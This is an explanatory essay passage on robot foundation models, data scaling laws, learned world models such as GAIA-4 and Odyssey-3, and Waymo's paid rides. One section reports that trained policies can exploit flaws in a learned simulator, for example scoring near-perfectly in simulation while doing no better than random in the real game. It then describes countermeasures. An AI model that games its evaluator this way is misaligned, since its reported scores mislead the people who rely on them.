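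NVIDIA also does not say that the robot learned the job from a single video. According to The Next Web, Skild usually finishes by fine-tuning the system for a specific job with a small amount of remote-control and deployment data. If Skild prepared the Foxconn robot that way, the robot's success would be evidence for the software in general, but not for S1's ability to do an unfamiliar job without retraining.

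## Do robot models improve predictably with more data?

S1's scores on unseen tasks rose as Skild increased the model's training data from 1,000 to 100,000 hours. Skild tested its own model, so the result would be stronger evidence if other developers saw the same pattern. Two competitors, Generalist AI and Physical Intelligence, have published evidence on what pre-training does for robots, and Generalist has fitted a formula to its measurements. Benaich doesn't include either company among the examples in his launch essay.

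### From a picture and a sentence to a movement

Many robot foundation models are vision-language-action models, like Google's RT-2. In the canteen, the instruction might be "put the mug in the rack". Software splits the camera images into small patches and the instruction into words or parts of words, then turns each piece, or token, into a list of numbers. A large neural network relates the tokens to one another, so the word "mug" affects how it processes the patches that show the mug.

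Developers often start from a network that has already learned from text and images on the web, which is how RT-2 could recognise Taylor Swift. Physical Intelligence built its π0.7 model on Gemma3, an open Google language model with 4 billion parameters, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. A smaller network with 860 million parameters, the "action expert", generates the movements. Generalist instead trained its GEN-1 model from scratch on its own recordings of physical work.

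The network outputs a short sequence of movements, often called an action chunk, which might cover the next second. The arm carries out some of it while the network prepares the next chunk from newer images. This gives a large network time to compute. Unlike a chatbot, which can pause between words, an arm has to keep moving smoothly while objects slip and new images arrive, as the tutorial *From π0 to π0.7* points out.

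Generating a chunk is difficult because there is often more than one good movement. Suppose a wine glass stands between the gripper and the mug, and half the demonstrations went round it on the left and half on the right. A network trained to output the single movement closest to all of them will output their average, and the gripper will hit the glass.

One solution is to treat movements like words. RT-2 divided each part of a movement, such as the change in height, into 256 levels and predicted the level for each part in turn. Because the network gives every level a probability, it can pick left or right instead of averaging them. This is slow, because if a movement has seven parts and the arm needs 50 positions a second, each second of motion takes 350 predictions. In January 2025 Physical Intelligence introduced FAST, a way of packing movements into fewer tokens, and said this let it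 train policies five times faster.

Flow matching produces the whole chunk at once from random numbers. During training, the program takes a recorded movement A and an equally long list of random numbers N, and mixes them as X = (1 − t)N + tA, where t lies between 0 and 1. The network receives X and t along with the images and the instruction, and learns to predict A − N, the direction from the random numbers to the recording. To act, the robot draws new random numbers and turns them into a movement in perhaps ten small steps, each in the direction the network predicts. Some draws will produce movements that pass to the left of the glass, and others to the right. Diffusion, an older, related method, usually trains the network to estimate the random part of the mixture, which software then removes in stages.

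### What ten times as much data buys

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's error to the amount of data, parameters or computing power its developer used. For data, it usually looks like this:

error = a·D^(−b) + c

D is the amount of data, and the developer fits the other three numbers to measurements. The exponent b controls how fast the error falls. The floor c is the error that would remain no matter how much data the developer collected. Some floor is inevitable when a model predicts what people do, because two people will load the same mug slightly differently and the picture of the mug doesn't show who will load it.

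The table illustrates the formula with the invented values a = 0.4, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, and with D in thousands of hours. The last column shows the forecast of a developer who has only the first two measurements and assumes there is no floor.

| Hours of data | Error | Forecast with no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 100,000 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

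Each tenfold increase in data halves the part of the error above the floor, since 10^(−0.3) is about one half. The improvement is predictable, but the same reduction in error takes more and more data. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 hours reduces the error by 0.20, while going from 100,000 to a million reduces it by only 0.05. The forecast in the last column is nearly right at first and then increasingly optimistic.

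Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, gives the clearest example of a scaling law for robots. Its formula is L(D) = (D_c/D)^α, where L is the prediction error on a task, D is the number of recorded movement sequences used in pre-training, and D_c and α are fitted numbers. The formula has no constant term, so the predicted error approaches zero as D grows. The company uses it to estimate how well a model for sorting, buttoning and hanging clothes would do after pre-training on a billion sequences, and to tell customers how much data they would need. The company doesn't give α in the text, so readers have to estimate the slope from a graph.

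The formula has no floor, so it implies that enough data would let a model predict people's movements perfectly, which can't be right. It may still fit Generalist's measurements very well, but using it to forecast far beyond their range, as in the invented example, is risky.

### Prediction error and finished jobs

L measures how far the model's next movement is from the one a person made in a recording the model hasn't trained on. A computer can check this on thousands of recordings without anyone having to run a robot and reset the objects after each attempt. But a low error doesn't guarantee a working robot. Much of a recording may show an arm travelling through empty space, and a model could predict that part accurately but still close the gripper too early. The recordings also mostly show situations that come up when a competent person is in control. A robot that has drifted two centimetres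 off course is in a situation unfamiliar to the model, and its next movement may take it further off.

Even if the chance of failing at each step falls steadily, the share of finished jobs won't rise steadily. Suppose a job has 20 steps, and every tenfold increase in data halves the chance of failing at each step, from 20 per cent to 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25. If the steps are independent, the robot will finish about 1, 12, 36, 60 and 78 per cent of its attempts. Someone who tracked only finished jobs might conclude that the first 90 per cent of the data had been wasted, or later that the robot had suddenly improved.

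Generalist therefore also measured success on real robots. It had pre-trained versions of GEN-0 on different portions of its 270,000 hours of recordings from homes, warehouses and other workplaces. It then trained each version further on 16 sets of tasks, including building with Lego and packing fast food. The versions with more pre-training had lower prediction errors on all 16.

Generalist tested its models on robots in blind comparisons, in which the judges don't know which model is in control. When each version had only 5.6 hours of task data, average success rose with the amount of pre-training. The best results, up to 99 per cent in some cases, came from full pre-training combined with more than 550 hours of task data. Different people collected the pre-training and task data in different places, so the model is unlikely to have seen the test tasks' surroundings during pre-training.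 Generalist plots the uncertainty of the averages but doesn't say how many attempts the robots made.

This is good evidence that pre-training helps and that more of it helps more. It also gives some reason to doubt Skild's suggestion that saving task data may be the only benefit of pre-training, since Generalist's best models had plenty of task data as well as pre-training. Settling that question would require comparing them with a model that had all 550 hours of task data and no pre-training.

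GEN-0's results are less direct evidence for Benaich's claim, which concerns unfamiliar tasks. All the robots in its success-rate tests had further training on the tasks being tested. For a task that Generalist withheld completely from training, it published a curve comparing prediction error across model sizes and amounts of computing power. S1's curve is still the closest match to what Benaich describes, despite the problems with its scoring.

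### From GEN-0 to GEN-1.5

In April 2026 Generalist announced GEN-1, which it pre-trained on more than 500,000 hours of data. It published success rates for three tasks, each needing about an hour of recordings from the robot.

| Task | GEN-0 design, no pre-training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |

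Pre-training raised the average success rate from 19 per cent to 64, as the first two columns of results show. The cause of the further rise to 99 is less clear. Generalist had less than doubled its data since GEN-0. With the invented exponent of 0.3, that would reduce the error above the floor by only about a sixth, whereas the failure rate fell from 36 per cent to 1. This comparison is rough, because failure rates and prediction errors can change at different rates. But Generalist also changed the training methods, let the robots learn from their own attempts, added human guidance and altered how the model runs. These changes probably account for much of the gain, and a scaling law for data doesn't predict their effects.

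One robot running GEN-1 packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row, which suggests a failure rate below about 1 in 600 if the run is typical. Another folded 200 boxes in a row, but a robot with a 99 per cent success rate would do that about one time in seven, so the run is only weak evidence of a higher rate. Generalist acknowledges that other tasks it tried did not reach 99 per cent, and that some jobs would require more than that.

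The company compares the step from GEN-0 to GEN-1 with the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which was good enough for a few jobs, such as writing advertisements. That comparison puts robotics' GPT-2 moment in November 2025, almost a year before Benaich described it as approaching.

GEN-1.5 followed in August. It averaged 59 per cent on ten short tasks from a single demonstration. The average rose to 83 per cent when Generalist AI updated the model's weights ten times using five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations. Earlier robot models could need tens of thousands of updates. The ten updates changed the weights by less than 0.15 per cent, which Generalist takes as a sign that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed.

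By then GEN-1.5 had been in pre-training for more than eight months, and its prediction error on held-out recordings was still falling. Generalist sees no sign yet of where the improvement will level off. But the company changed the model's design and training methods several times over those months, so the falling error can't show how much the extra data contributed.

One test suggests how far the model can depart from its training. After the model trained on five minutes of examples of brushing a block into a bowl, testers gave the robot a dustpan, and it used the dustpan to lift the block and tip it in. Generalist searched descriptions of almost 1.9 million scenes in its pre-training data and found nothing closely similar. The search could have missed details that nobody wrote down, but it is more useful than just asserting that the task was new.

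### Physical Intelligence's π models

Physical Intelligence released π0, the first in a series of models, in October 2024. It followed in April 2025 with π0.5, which could control a wheeled robot as it tidied a kitchen or bedroom it had never been in. In November 2025 the company released π*0.6, which added the ability to learn from experience.

Reinforcement learning trains a robot on its own experience, including its mistakes, to address the problem of robots drifting into situations that no person recorded. The robot attempts a job many times, a person or a program judges each attempt, and training makes the movements that led to good outcomes more likely. Physical Intelligence says that this improves both the success rate and the amount of work a robot gets through.

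π0.7 is the model with the most direct bearing on unfamiliar tasks. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes it as the company's first to show signs of "compositional generalization", which means combining parts of known tasks to do a new one. It used kitchen appliances that were new to it, and it folded laundry with a robot for which the company had no laundry recordings. The company adds that it matched specialised models on a wide range of dexterous tasks. The accompanying paper, *π0.7* (2026), covers tests on several kinds of robot.

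"Unseen" also means different things in different tests. In the laundry test, the pairing of robot and task was new. In an air fryer test, the task itself was new. According to Live in the Future's *It Cooked a Sweet Potato. The Valuation*, the training data contained two recordings involving an air fryer, one of a robot pushing it shut and one of a robot putting a plastic bottle inside. Neither showed a robot cooking, yet π0.7 cooked a sweet potato. Because the recordings covered some of the appliance's moving parts, the achievement was combining that data with skills learned elsewhere.

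The π models have improved steadily, but Physical Intelligence changed its methods with each version, so the series doesn't show how much of the improvement came from more data. The Decoder reports that the company considers the training recipe more important than π0.7's architecture. In an account that Physical Intelligence published, a partner that uses the models to pack online orders describes a "significant step up" with each generation from π0 to π0.6.

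### Where the recordings come from

In his sentence about the GPT-2 moment, Benaich doesn't say which new data collection methods and hardware he means. Developers have five main sources.

| Source | What it offers | What it costs or lacks |
|---|---|---|
| People steering robots | The robot's own images and movements | A robot for every operator; slow, hesitant movements |
| Grippers or gloves that people wear | Natural movements at full speed, without a robot | Wages and devices; the model must still adapt to a robot's body |
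| Ordinary video of people | A vast supply that already exists | No record of force or touch, and no exact hand positions |
| Simulation | Many attempts at once, with nothing to break | Computing and engineering time; poor accuracy for cloth and liquids |
| Robots at work | Real mistakes and real conditions | A robot good enough to employ; many repeats of the same job |

Wearable devices seem the most important of the new methods for collecting data. Generalist pre-trained GEN-0 and GEN-1 without any robot data, using cheap devices that people wore while they worked. The company says that people who steer a robot instead can't feel what the gripper touches, have to deal with a delay in its response, and can struggle to see what is going on. They therefore move slowly, and a model that copies them tends to be slow too. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for GEN-0 and π0,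 and Generalist thinks its recordings of people moving quickly are part of the reason.

The devices also make it easier to scale up data collection. In November 2025 Generalist was collecting more than 10,000 hours of data a week, as much as 250 people could record in 40-hour weeks. Collecting data at that rate by steering robots would take at least 250 robots running all day, whereas Google had 13 for RT-2. At 10,000 hours a week, 270,000 hours would grow to about 490,000 in five months, which is consistent with the more than 500,000 hours Generalist reported in April.

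At 10,000 hours a week, a tenfold increase from 500,000 hours of data to 5 million would take almost nine years. Generalist says its collection is speeding up, but under a scaling law, a similar gain after that would require another tenfold increase.

Video of people could supply far more training data. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that robot models become able to use human video for robot tasks as they are scaled up. If that is right, developers may have to collect a lot of expensive robot data before cheap human video becomes useful.

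Simulation can provide a wider variety of robot bodies than would be practical to build. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) generated about 1,000 simulated bodies, split almost equally among humanoids, four-legged robots and six-legged robots, and trained one policy to control them all. The policy then worked on real robots without further training, even when the researchers restricted how far some joints could move. This supports Skild's hope that a model can learn things that apply to many bodies. But all the bodies had legs, and adjusting to a restricted joint is a different problem from learning to hold a mug with five fingers instead of two.

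Robots at work still supply little of the training data, but companies are preparing to collect more from them. Since October 2026, Physical Intelligence has let customers in a trial programme upload their own recordings and fine-tune its models for their robots. This spreads the work of collecting data among the businesses that need it, though a canteen, for example, would still have to make recordings with its own mugs.

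### When more data does not help

Small models can stop benefiting from more data. On the withheld task, the prediction error of Generalist's 1-billion-parameter GEN-0 models soon levelled off, while models with 6 and 7 billion parameters, which cost more to run, continued to improve. The company calls this plateau ossification. Researchers had seen it in language models with around 10 million parameters, a hundredth of the size. A developer who tested only the smaller robot model might have concluded that robot models don't follow a scaling law.

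Adding a different kind of data can also make results worse. Generalist compared eight pre-training datasets from three suppliers by pre-training a model on each and fine-tuning it on ten sets of long tasks. For one supplier, it tried recordings of people doing whatever they liked, recordings of somewhat more specific activities, and a combination of the two. Prediction error, the measure used in Generalist's scaling law, was about 3 per cent higher with the combination than with either kind alone, for all three groups of tasks. The combination did better than either on a second measure, which favours models that predict one plausible movement instead of averaging several. Generalist doesn't give the sizes of the datasets, and it didn't publish robot success rates for this comparison, so it is unclear which measure better reflects how well the robots would perform.

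Generalist concludes that the quality and diversity of data matter more than the amount. The formula measures data only by amount, D, so it can predict the effect of more data only if the new recordings are as varied and carefully made as the old ones. Maintaining that standard may become harder as a company moves on from the easiest places to record.

Transfer to new places and tasks is also less common than the best demonstrations suggest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calls limited transfer the main obstacle to using robots beyond narrow jobs. It found that most demonstrations involve robots fine-tuned for particular tasks in particular settings, and advises against assuming that robots can transfer their skills where nobody has shown it. GEN-1's 99 per cent results, for example, relied on an hour of practice data for each task. π0.5's work in unfamiliar kitchens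 and π0.7's use of an air fryer are exceptions. GEN-1.5 can learn a skill from a single demonstration without the practice data, but Generalist AI says that skills learned this way are more brittle than those learned through fine-tuning.

Recent progress may owe less to robot data than these companies' results imply. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, ranks two general-purpose language models at the top, ahead of every system designed specifically to control robots. The best score on precision tasks did not measurably improve between August 2025 and August 2026, while Generalist's collection passed half a million hours. The score then rose sharply within three months. Benaich could reasonably count this as a success for broad pre-training, since general-purpose models are trained on very broad data. But it would be a different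 route from the one in Skild's chart, and a curve based on hours of physical recordings would not have predicted it.

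## How can a learned simulation train or test a robot?

The world models that Benaich hopes will save demonstrations have a short mathematical definition. Each one is a probability distribution over the next observation:

p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ)

Here o is an observation, such as a camera image, a is an action, and t is the time step. The model assigns a probability to each possible next image, based on everything the robot has seen and done so far. Software can connect a world model and a policy in a loop. In the canteen, the loop would start with a real picture of the tray. The policy chooses a small movement, the world model generates the picture that would follow, and the policy uses that picture to choose its next movement.

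This arrangement is a closed-loop simulation, which *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) defines as one where the policy's actions update the simulator and so influence what the policy observes next. In an open-loop test, the policy receives the same recorded images whatever it does. This test can show that a movement was wrong, but not what would have happened next.

The model predicts a distribution of outcomes because the images rarely determine what will happen. A mug held by its rim, for example, may slip left or right. Averaging the two outcomes would produce a blurred image, so the model samples one according to its probability. Running the simulation many times gives a range of results.

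### Video generators and physics simulators

An ordinary video generator doesn't take a robot's actions as input. Given the words "a robot loads a mug", it will produce a plausible clip, but it can't be used to test what would happen if the gripper closed two centimetres too high. NVIDIA trained its Cosmos 3 world model on almost a billion images, 400 million videos, and records of actions by people and robots. According to Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026), the action data separates Cosmos 3 from a regular video generator.

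Developers often turn a video generator into a world model. Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) describes a world model built on its video generator, Gen-4.5. The world model produces one frame at a time, and the user can control it with camera movements, robot commands or sound.

Most video comes without a record of actions. An inverse dynamics model can infer the missing actions by comparing the images before and after a change. NVIDIA lists inverse dynamics among the abilities of Cosmos 3. If the inferred actions are accurate enough, a developer can use them to label ordinary video and train on it too.

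Hand-built physics simulators do accept actions as input, but engineers have to specify how the world works. Someone enters the mug's shape, weight and friction, and a program calculates its motion from the laws of mechanics, so the mug won't vanish when the arm passes in front of it. However, someone has to build every scene, and the motion of cloth and liquids is hard to calculate. A learned simulator can start from a photograph of the canteen and reproduce whatever its training recordings contained, including wet towels, but it doesn't guarantee that the mug will keep its shape or stay in the picture.

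Wang, Chou and colleagues combine features of both in *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation*. Their simulator for two-armed robots represents the scene in three dimensions instead of as flat pictures. It can show the same prediction from any camera position, add signals from touch sensors, and run at more than 50 frames a second on one graphics card. Its motion is still learned, and the demonstration page warns that the cloth will look strange if users push the arms into positions the training data doesn't cover.

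### What developers use them for

A world model's predictions have three main uses, which NVIDIA names as planning, evaluation and data generation.

Evaluation means testing a policy. A real robot would need about 33 hours to try two versions of the mug policy 1,000 times each, at a minute per attempt, and someone would have to reset the tray and clear away broken mugs. A world model could run the attempts in parallel and vary the mugs and the lighting. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) argues that physical testing holds robotics back because failures are slow to find and costly to recover from. The company develops software that turns one real task into many adjustable simulations.

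A learned simulation can also test alternatives to a decision a machine has already made. Waymo (2026) uses its world model to replay recorded drives with the car acting differently, for example to check whether it could have safely gone ahead when it had yielded. The model can also generate events that a test fleet might never encounter, such as an elephant in the road.

In data generation, the simulator produces experience for the policy to learn from. The policy practises a job there by reinforcement learning, and a program scores the predicted outcomes. A driving company could turn a few seconds of a recorded near miss into thousands of practice attempts. This use is the most relevant to Benaich's point about demonstrations, because the policy practises situations that nobody has recorded.

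In planning, the robot uses the world model while it works. It considers, say, 50 possible movements lasting two seconds each, predicts the result of each one, and carries out the first part of the best. Then it takes a new picture and repeats the process. Each decision would require 100 seconds of predicted video, so planning needs a very fast model or a way to predict results that takes less computation than generating full images.

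A simulation used for planning can be somewhat inaccurate, because each new picture corrects the last prediction. Testing a robot on a whole job requires more accuracy, because no new pictures correct the simulation along the way. Training requires the most, because the policy adapts to whatever the simulator rewards, even when the simulator is wrong.

### GAIA-4 and traffic that does not react

The *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a Wayve model that generates video from several car cameras at once, for roads in Britain, the United States and Germany. Its inputs include the car's motion, the arrangement of other road users, the surroundings and the road layout. With GAIA-3, Wayve shifted its focus from producing realistic video to measuring how well an AI driver performs. A tester could, for instance, repeat a scene as a different vehicle's cameras would have recorded it.

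GAIA-4 makes recorded scenes interactive. Benaich, an investor in Wayve, says the AI driver's steering and braking change what it sees next, while other road users follow the paths they took in the recording.

Any simulator of this kind has to show views that the original cameras never captured. Some simulators rebuild the recorded street in three dimensions and move a virtual camera through it. These look realistic near the original route, but *NVIDIA OmniDreams* notes that they struggle with new or fast-changing scenes because they depend on what the cameras recorded. A generative model can fill in what the cameras missed. In NVIDIA's example, the car turns right at a junction where the recorded car went straight on. The model has to invent any part of the side street that the cameras didn't see, so the test shows how the driver copes with a plausible street, which may differ from the real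 one.

A more basic limit is that other road users follow fixed paths. Suppose that in the recording a person drives at 54 km/h, or 15 metres per second, with another car 20 metres behind. The person brakes firmly, slowing by 5 metres per second every second. The driver behind brakes equally hard one second later and stops 5 metres short of the first car.

If an AI driver replaces the person in the first car and brakes one second earlier, perhaps because it noticed a child near the kerb sooner, it stops 15 metres before the point where the person stopped. The car behind still follows its recorded path and starts braking two seconds after the AI does, so it hits the AI's car at 36 km/h just as that car comes to a halt. A real driver would have seen the brake lights sooner and again stopped 5 metres short.

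The simulation would therefore record a crash caused by cautious driving. In this example, braking just 0.4 seconds earlier than the person did would be enough to cause the crash. Training the AI driver on such results without correcting them would teach it to brake later.

The opposite error is harder to notice. Suppose an oncoming driver slowed down in the recording because the person had signalled and edged forward. Even if the AI driver gives no signal, the oncoming car will slow down, and the AI will pass a test it might have failed on a real road.

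| Safety question | Can a simulation with recorded traffic answer it? |
|---|---|
| Does the AI driver stop for a pedestrian who steps out without looking? | Mostly, since the pedestrian would have walked the same way |
| Does it return to its lane after a small steering error? | Yes, if the generated images are accurate |
| Would an early or hard stop cause a crash from behind? | No, because the car behind cannot react |
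| Can it join a busy motorway? | No, because nobody will make room for it |
| Do other people understand what it is about to do? | No, because their movements don't depend on it |

Testers can reduce the problem by not counting collisions from behind, or by ending each test once the AI driver strays too far from the recorded route. A fuller solution is to give the other road users their own policies. The result then depends on how realistic those policies are, particularly in emergencies, for which there is little data, whereas recorded paths come from real drivers.

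The essay doesn't compare GAIA-4 with real driving. For GAIA-3, Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Wayve said early studies found simulated testing "closely mirrors real-world driving results", and that the rejection rate for synthetic tests had fallen fivefold. Wayve's statement includes no figure for how close the match is. Even a good match for GAIA-3 wouldn't automatically carry over to GAIA-4, because when a simulator lets the driver leave the recorded route, simulation gets harder the further the driver goes.

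### Odyssey-3 as the starting point for a policy

Odyssey's technology chief, Hawke, was a founding engineer at Wayve. In Air Street Press' *From driving the world to dreaming it*, he describes the aim as a representation "richer than language", built from raw sights and sounds. He says almost nobody understood world models when Odyssey first tried to raise money, but attitudes changed around November 2025.

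*Introducing Odyssey-2 Max* (Cameron, 2026) presented the company's previous model in April, a simulator trained to predict the next state of a scene. Odyssey-3 followed on 8 October, the day Benaich published his report. It has 14 billion parameters, according to *오디세이, 영상으로 학습한 월드모델 하나로 로봇팔·휴머노이드·자동차까지 움직인다* (송, 2026). *Odyssey-3 基础世界模型登场* (杨, 2026) describes its design as an autoregressive diffusion transformer. "Autoregressive" means that it generates a scene in order, basing each new part on the earlier ones and on the user's latest input. Some robot policies also use diffusion, to generate movements.

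Odyssey can use the model as a simulator, but the robot results that Benaich cites use it as the starting point for a policy. The model first learns from a large amount of visual data, without any information about which robot it will control. Odyssey then trains it on demonstrations from a particular robot, so it learns to output movements. The reasoning is that a network can't predict well how a mug will fall unless it represents where the mug is and how it is moving, and a policy needs that information too. Many vision-language-action models instead start from a network that learned from text and still images, which contain much less information about motion.

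*Odyssey-3 world model controls robots, cars and drones from one base* (Popa, 2026) reports results in six areas: robot arms, humanoids, cars, drones, environments for training AI agents, and the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The arms completed tasks after training on tens of hours of demonstrations. They also recovered from errors that the demonstrations didn't contain, such as a missed grasp.

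Neither Popa nor Benaich names the arms' tasks or gives the number of attempts, the success rate or a comparison model. This makes the result much harder to assess than Skild's, which at least came with a score and a baseline. 송 mentions one specific demonstration, switching on a lamp, which cost 20 cents.

Tens of hours is also not an especially small amount of data by current standards. Generalist needed about an hour of recordings per task for GEN-1's 99 per cent results. Odyssey needed about as much per task if its tens of hours covered 20 or 30 tasks, but far more if they covered only one. A closer precedent is Meta's V-JEPA 2, which also learned from video first and used 62 hours of robot data.

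The recoveries may be weak evidence of generalisation, because the policy may not have needed to learn anything about grasping that the demonstrations didn't show. A missed grasp may be the easiest kind of failure to recover from. After a miss, the mug is still on the tray and the scene looks almost as it did before the attempt, so a policy that only responds to the current image may reach for the mug again. Knocking the mug over would be a better test, because the robot would face a scene unlike the start of any demonstration. Odyssey could also train the same network on the same demonstrations without the visual pre-training. If that version recovered just as often, the pre-training wouldn't explain the recoveries.

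Flexion, a robotics company, built humanoid policies on Odyssey-3, and Odyssey says these worked despite lighting changes that made the baselines fail. Visual pre-training could plausibly help here, since a large collection of video shows objects in many kinds of light. Popa doesn't identify the baselines or say how often each policy succeeded.

Odyssey drove a car on real roads in India with a policy trained on even less data, about 20 hours of driving. At an average of 30 km/h, that would be only 600 kilometres. This is impressively little data for Indian traffic, which can be demanding, but Popa doesn't say how far the car drove or how often a person had to take over (the intervention rate). Without those figures, a video can't show whether the car can drive well for a month or only for five minutes.

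Odyssey gives scores for its model's predictions on Physics-IQ Verified, a benchmark from Anates Labs and DeepMind. The video-to-video test shows a model the start of a filmed experiment in mechanics, fluids, optics, magnetism or heat, and compares the model's continuation with what really happened. The larger version of Odyssey's model, Odyssey-3 Pro, scored 66.1, the highest reported on that test. The comparison includes models from NVIDIA and from Black Forest Labs, another of Benaich's investments.

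The score of 66.1 is based on the best of eight attempts at each task. If the scores for a task had a standard deviation of about 5 points, choosing the best of eight would add around 7 points, so a single attempt would average about 59. A robot can't benefit from this because it would have to choose among eight predictions before knowing which was right. The test also involves no actions. A model could continue a film of a rolling ball perfectly and still be wrong about what happens when a gripper stops the ball. To test cause and effect, a benchmark has to start from one scene, apply two different actions and check whether the predictions differ in the right way.

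In Odyssey's own evaluation on another benchmark, WorldMark, the model ranked first in three of four categories. According to 杨, these were first-person stylised, third-person realistic and third-person stylised scenes. Judging by their names, the fourth category is probably first-person realistic scenes, which most resemble what a robot's cameras see.

More than ten physical AI companies have licensed Odyssey-3, according to 송. That shows demand, though companies license new technology to try it as well as to rely on it.

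### Do simulated scores match real ones?

A simulator can be useful for choosing between policies even if its scores are wrong. Consider four invented mug policies:

| Policy | Real success rate | Simulated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60% |
| B | 40% | 70% |
| C | 60% | 80% |
| D | 80% | 90% |

The correlation between the two columns is a perfect 1, because each rise of 20 points in reality goes with a rise of 10 points in the simulator. A developer who used the simulator to pick the best policy would correctly choose D. But a canteen that relied on the simulated score would expect 100 broken or misplaced mugs in every 1,000 and get 200.

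A high correlation is also easier to achieve when the policies differ greatly in performance. Almost any simulator can separate a policy that works 20 per cent of the time from one that works 80 per cent of the time, but developers more often need to know whether the latest change raised success from 78 to 81 per cent. Correlations measured on only a few policies are also imprecise. With eight policies, a measured correlation of 0.95 is compatible with a true correlation between about 0.74 and 0.99.

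In 2025 a Google DeepMind team compared predictions from a simulator based on Veo, the company's video generator, with more than 1,600 real trials. The trials covered eight versions of a robot policy and five tasks for a two-armed robot. The simulator predicted which versions would do better, including in scenes with new objects and backgrounds. This is much stronger evidence than a realistic-looking clip. It supports using learned simulators to compare policies, but is weaker support for using them to estimate how often a robot will fail at a customer's site. The evidence also comes from Google, which built both the simulator and the policies.

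Simulated scores can be too high partly because recordings of robots often show success. People who collect demonstrations try to do the task properly and may delete failed attempts. A world model trained on these recordings has thousands of examples of grippers closing around mugs and few of grippers closing too early, so it may generate a successful grasp when the real gripper would have missed. The simulator needs recordings of failures to be a fair test. A developer can collect them by running imperfect policies on real robots, but this reduces the saving that simulation was supposed to provide.

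World models are improving quickly in other respects. Three weeks after Benaich's report, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind model that simulates worlds in real time, with sound, more advanced physics and natural human movement. Better physics should help robots, but a simulated scene can look right to a person and still be off by a few millimetres, which can be enough to make a gripper miss the handle of a mug.

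### Errors that build up

After the first step of a simulation, a world model uses its own output as input. A small mistake in one image can therefore affect the next, and the model may never have trained on images with that kind of mistake. Similarly, a robot policy that drifts off course may encounter situations that were not in its training data.

A simple formula shows how much this can matter. Let eₜ be the error in the mug's position after t steps, d the new error added at each step, and g the factor by which the existing error grows or shrinks:

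eₜ₊₁ = g·eₜ + d

If the error starts at zero and d is a tenth of a millimetre, the results are as follows.

| Growth factor g | Error after 10 steps | Error after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 mm | 1 mm |
| 1.0 | 1 mm | 5 mm |
| 1.1 | 1.6 mm | 116 mm |

The factor depends on the situation. Errors shrink when a mug slides into a slot in the rack, because the sides of the slot guide it to the same place, but they grow when a mug is balanced on the edge of the tray, because a tiny difference decides whether it falls. At ten images a second, 50 steps cover only five seconds, and a ten-minute job like those in Skild's videos would take 6,000 steps.

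Images also leave out whatever is hidden from view. If the arm hides the mug for several seconds, the model has to reconstruct the mug from earlier images, and the mug might reappear in a different colour or not at all. A three-dimensional representation like the one Wang and colleagues use can help, because it can keep the mug's place in the scene while the mug is hidden.

The simplest remedy is to keep simulations short and start each one from a real recording. A developer could test the mug job in five-second pieces, though this would miss failures that develop slowly. Another remedy is to train the world model on sequences that include its own earlier predictions, so that it learns to correct them. Tying part of the simulation to recorded data also helps. In GAIA-4, other drivers follow recorded paths, which prevents them from reacting but also keeps them from drifting into positions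 that no real driver would take.

### Policies that exploit the simulator

Training against a simulator also favours actions whose chances of success the simulator overestimates, because training selects whatever scores well. Suppose a robot compares 100 movements that would each succeed half the time, and the simulator's estimates are typically wrong by 10 points in either direction. The movement with the highest estimate will appear to have about a 75 per cent chance of success, although its real chance is still 50 per cent. The effect grows with the number of movements the robot compares.

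David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed in 2018 that a policy can exploit flaws in a learned simulation. They trained a policy inside a learned model of a video game in which the player dodges fireballs. When the model's predictions contained very little randomness, the policy survived for nearly all of the 2,100 possible time steps in the simulation but fewer than 200 in the real game, about the same as moving at random. It had found ways of moving that often kept the simulated monsters from firing. When the researchers made the model more random, these tricks stopped working reliably. The policy's score fell to about 900 in the simulation but rose to about 1,100 in the real game.

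A robot might similarly learn to touch the mug in a way that makes it stick to the gripper in the generated images. Besides adding randomness, developers can train several world models and penalise movements on which their predictions disagree, since disagreement often means that the models had little data on those movements. This fails if all the models learned the same mistake from the same recordings. Developers can also run the new policy on a real robot, record what happens and retrain the world model on the results. The mug would fall off the real gripper, and the next version of the simulator would include the fall.

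With these precautions, the method can work outside the laboratory. Driving policies trained in learned simulators have steered real cars in driver-assistance systems, where a person remains responsible for the driving.

A policy trained only on real demonstrations cannot have learned to exploit the simulator's errors, so testing it there is safer. But if a developer tests hundreds of versions and always keeps the one with the highest simulated score, the selection will gradually favour versions that benefit from those errors. To detect this, the developer needs real-robot tests that were not used to choose the policy.

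## Where are robots and driverless cars already doing paid work?

Among Benaich's examples, Waymo's taxis have by far the longest public record of paid work. The headline figure on the report's robotics page, which PyTorchKR reproduces, is 220 million driverless miles. This matches the total of more than 220 million miles through the end of March that Waymo (2026) reported in June, so the figure was six months old when Benaich published it. Waymo has since reported 271.3 million miles through June 2026, an increase of about 50 million in three months, or nearly 4 million a week.

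The driver's seat was empty for all of these miles, but they include unpaid driving to collect passengers and to recharge, so rides are a better measure of paid work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that Waymo provided about 450,000 trips a week in five American cities in 2025. The Rundown Robotics' *Waymo hits 500K weekly rides* gives a later figure of 500,000 paid rides a week in ten cities, ten times the number less than two years earlier.

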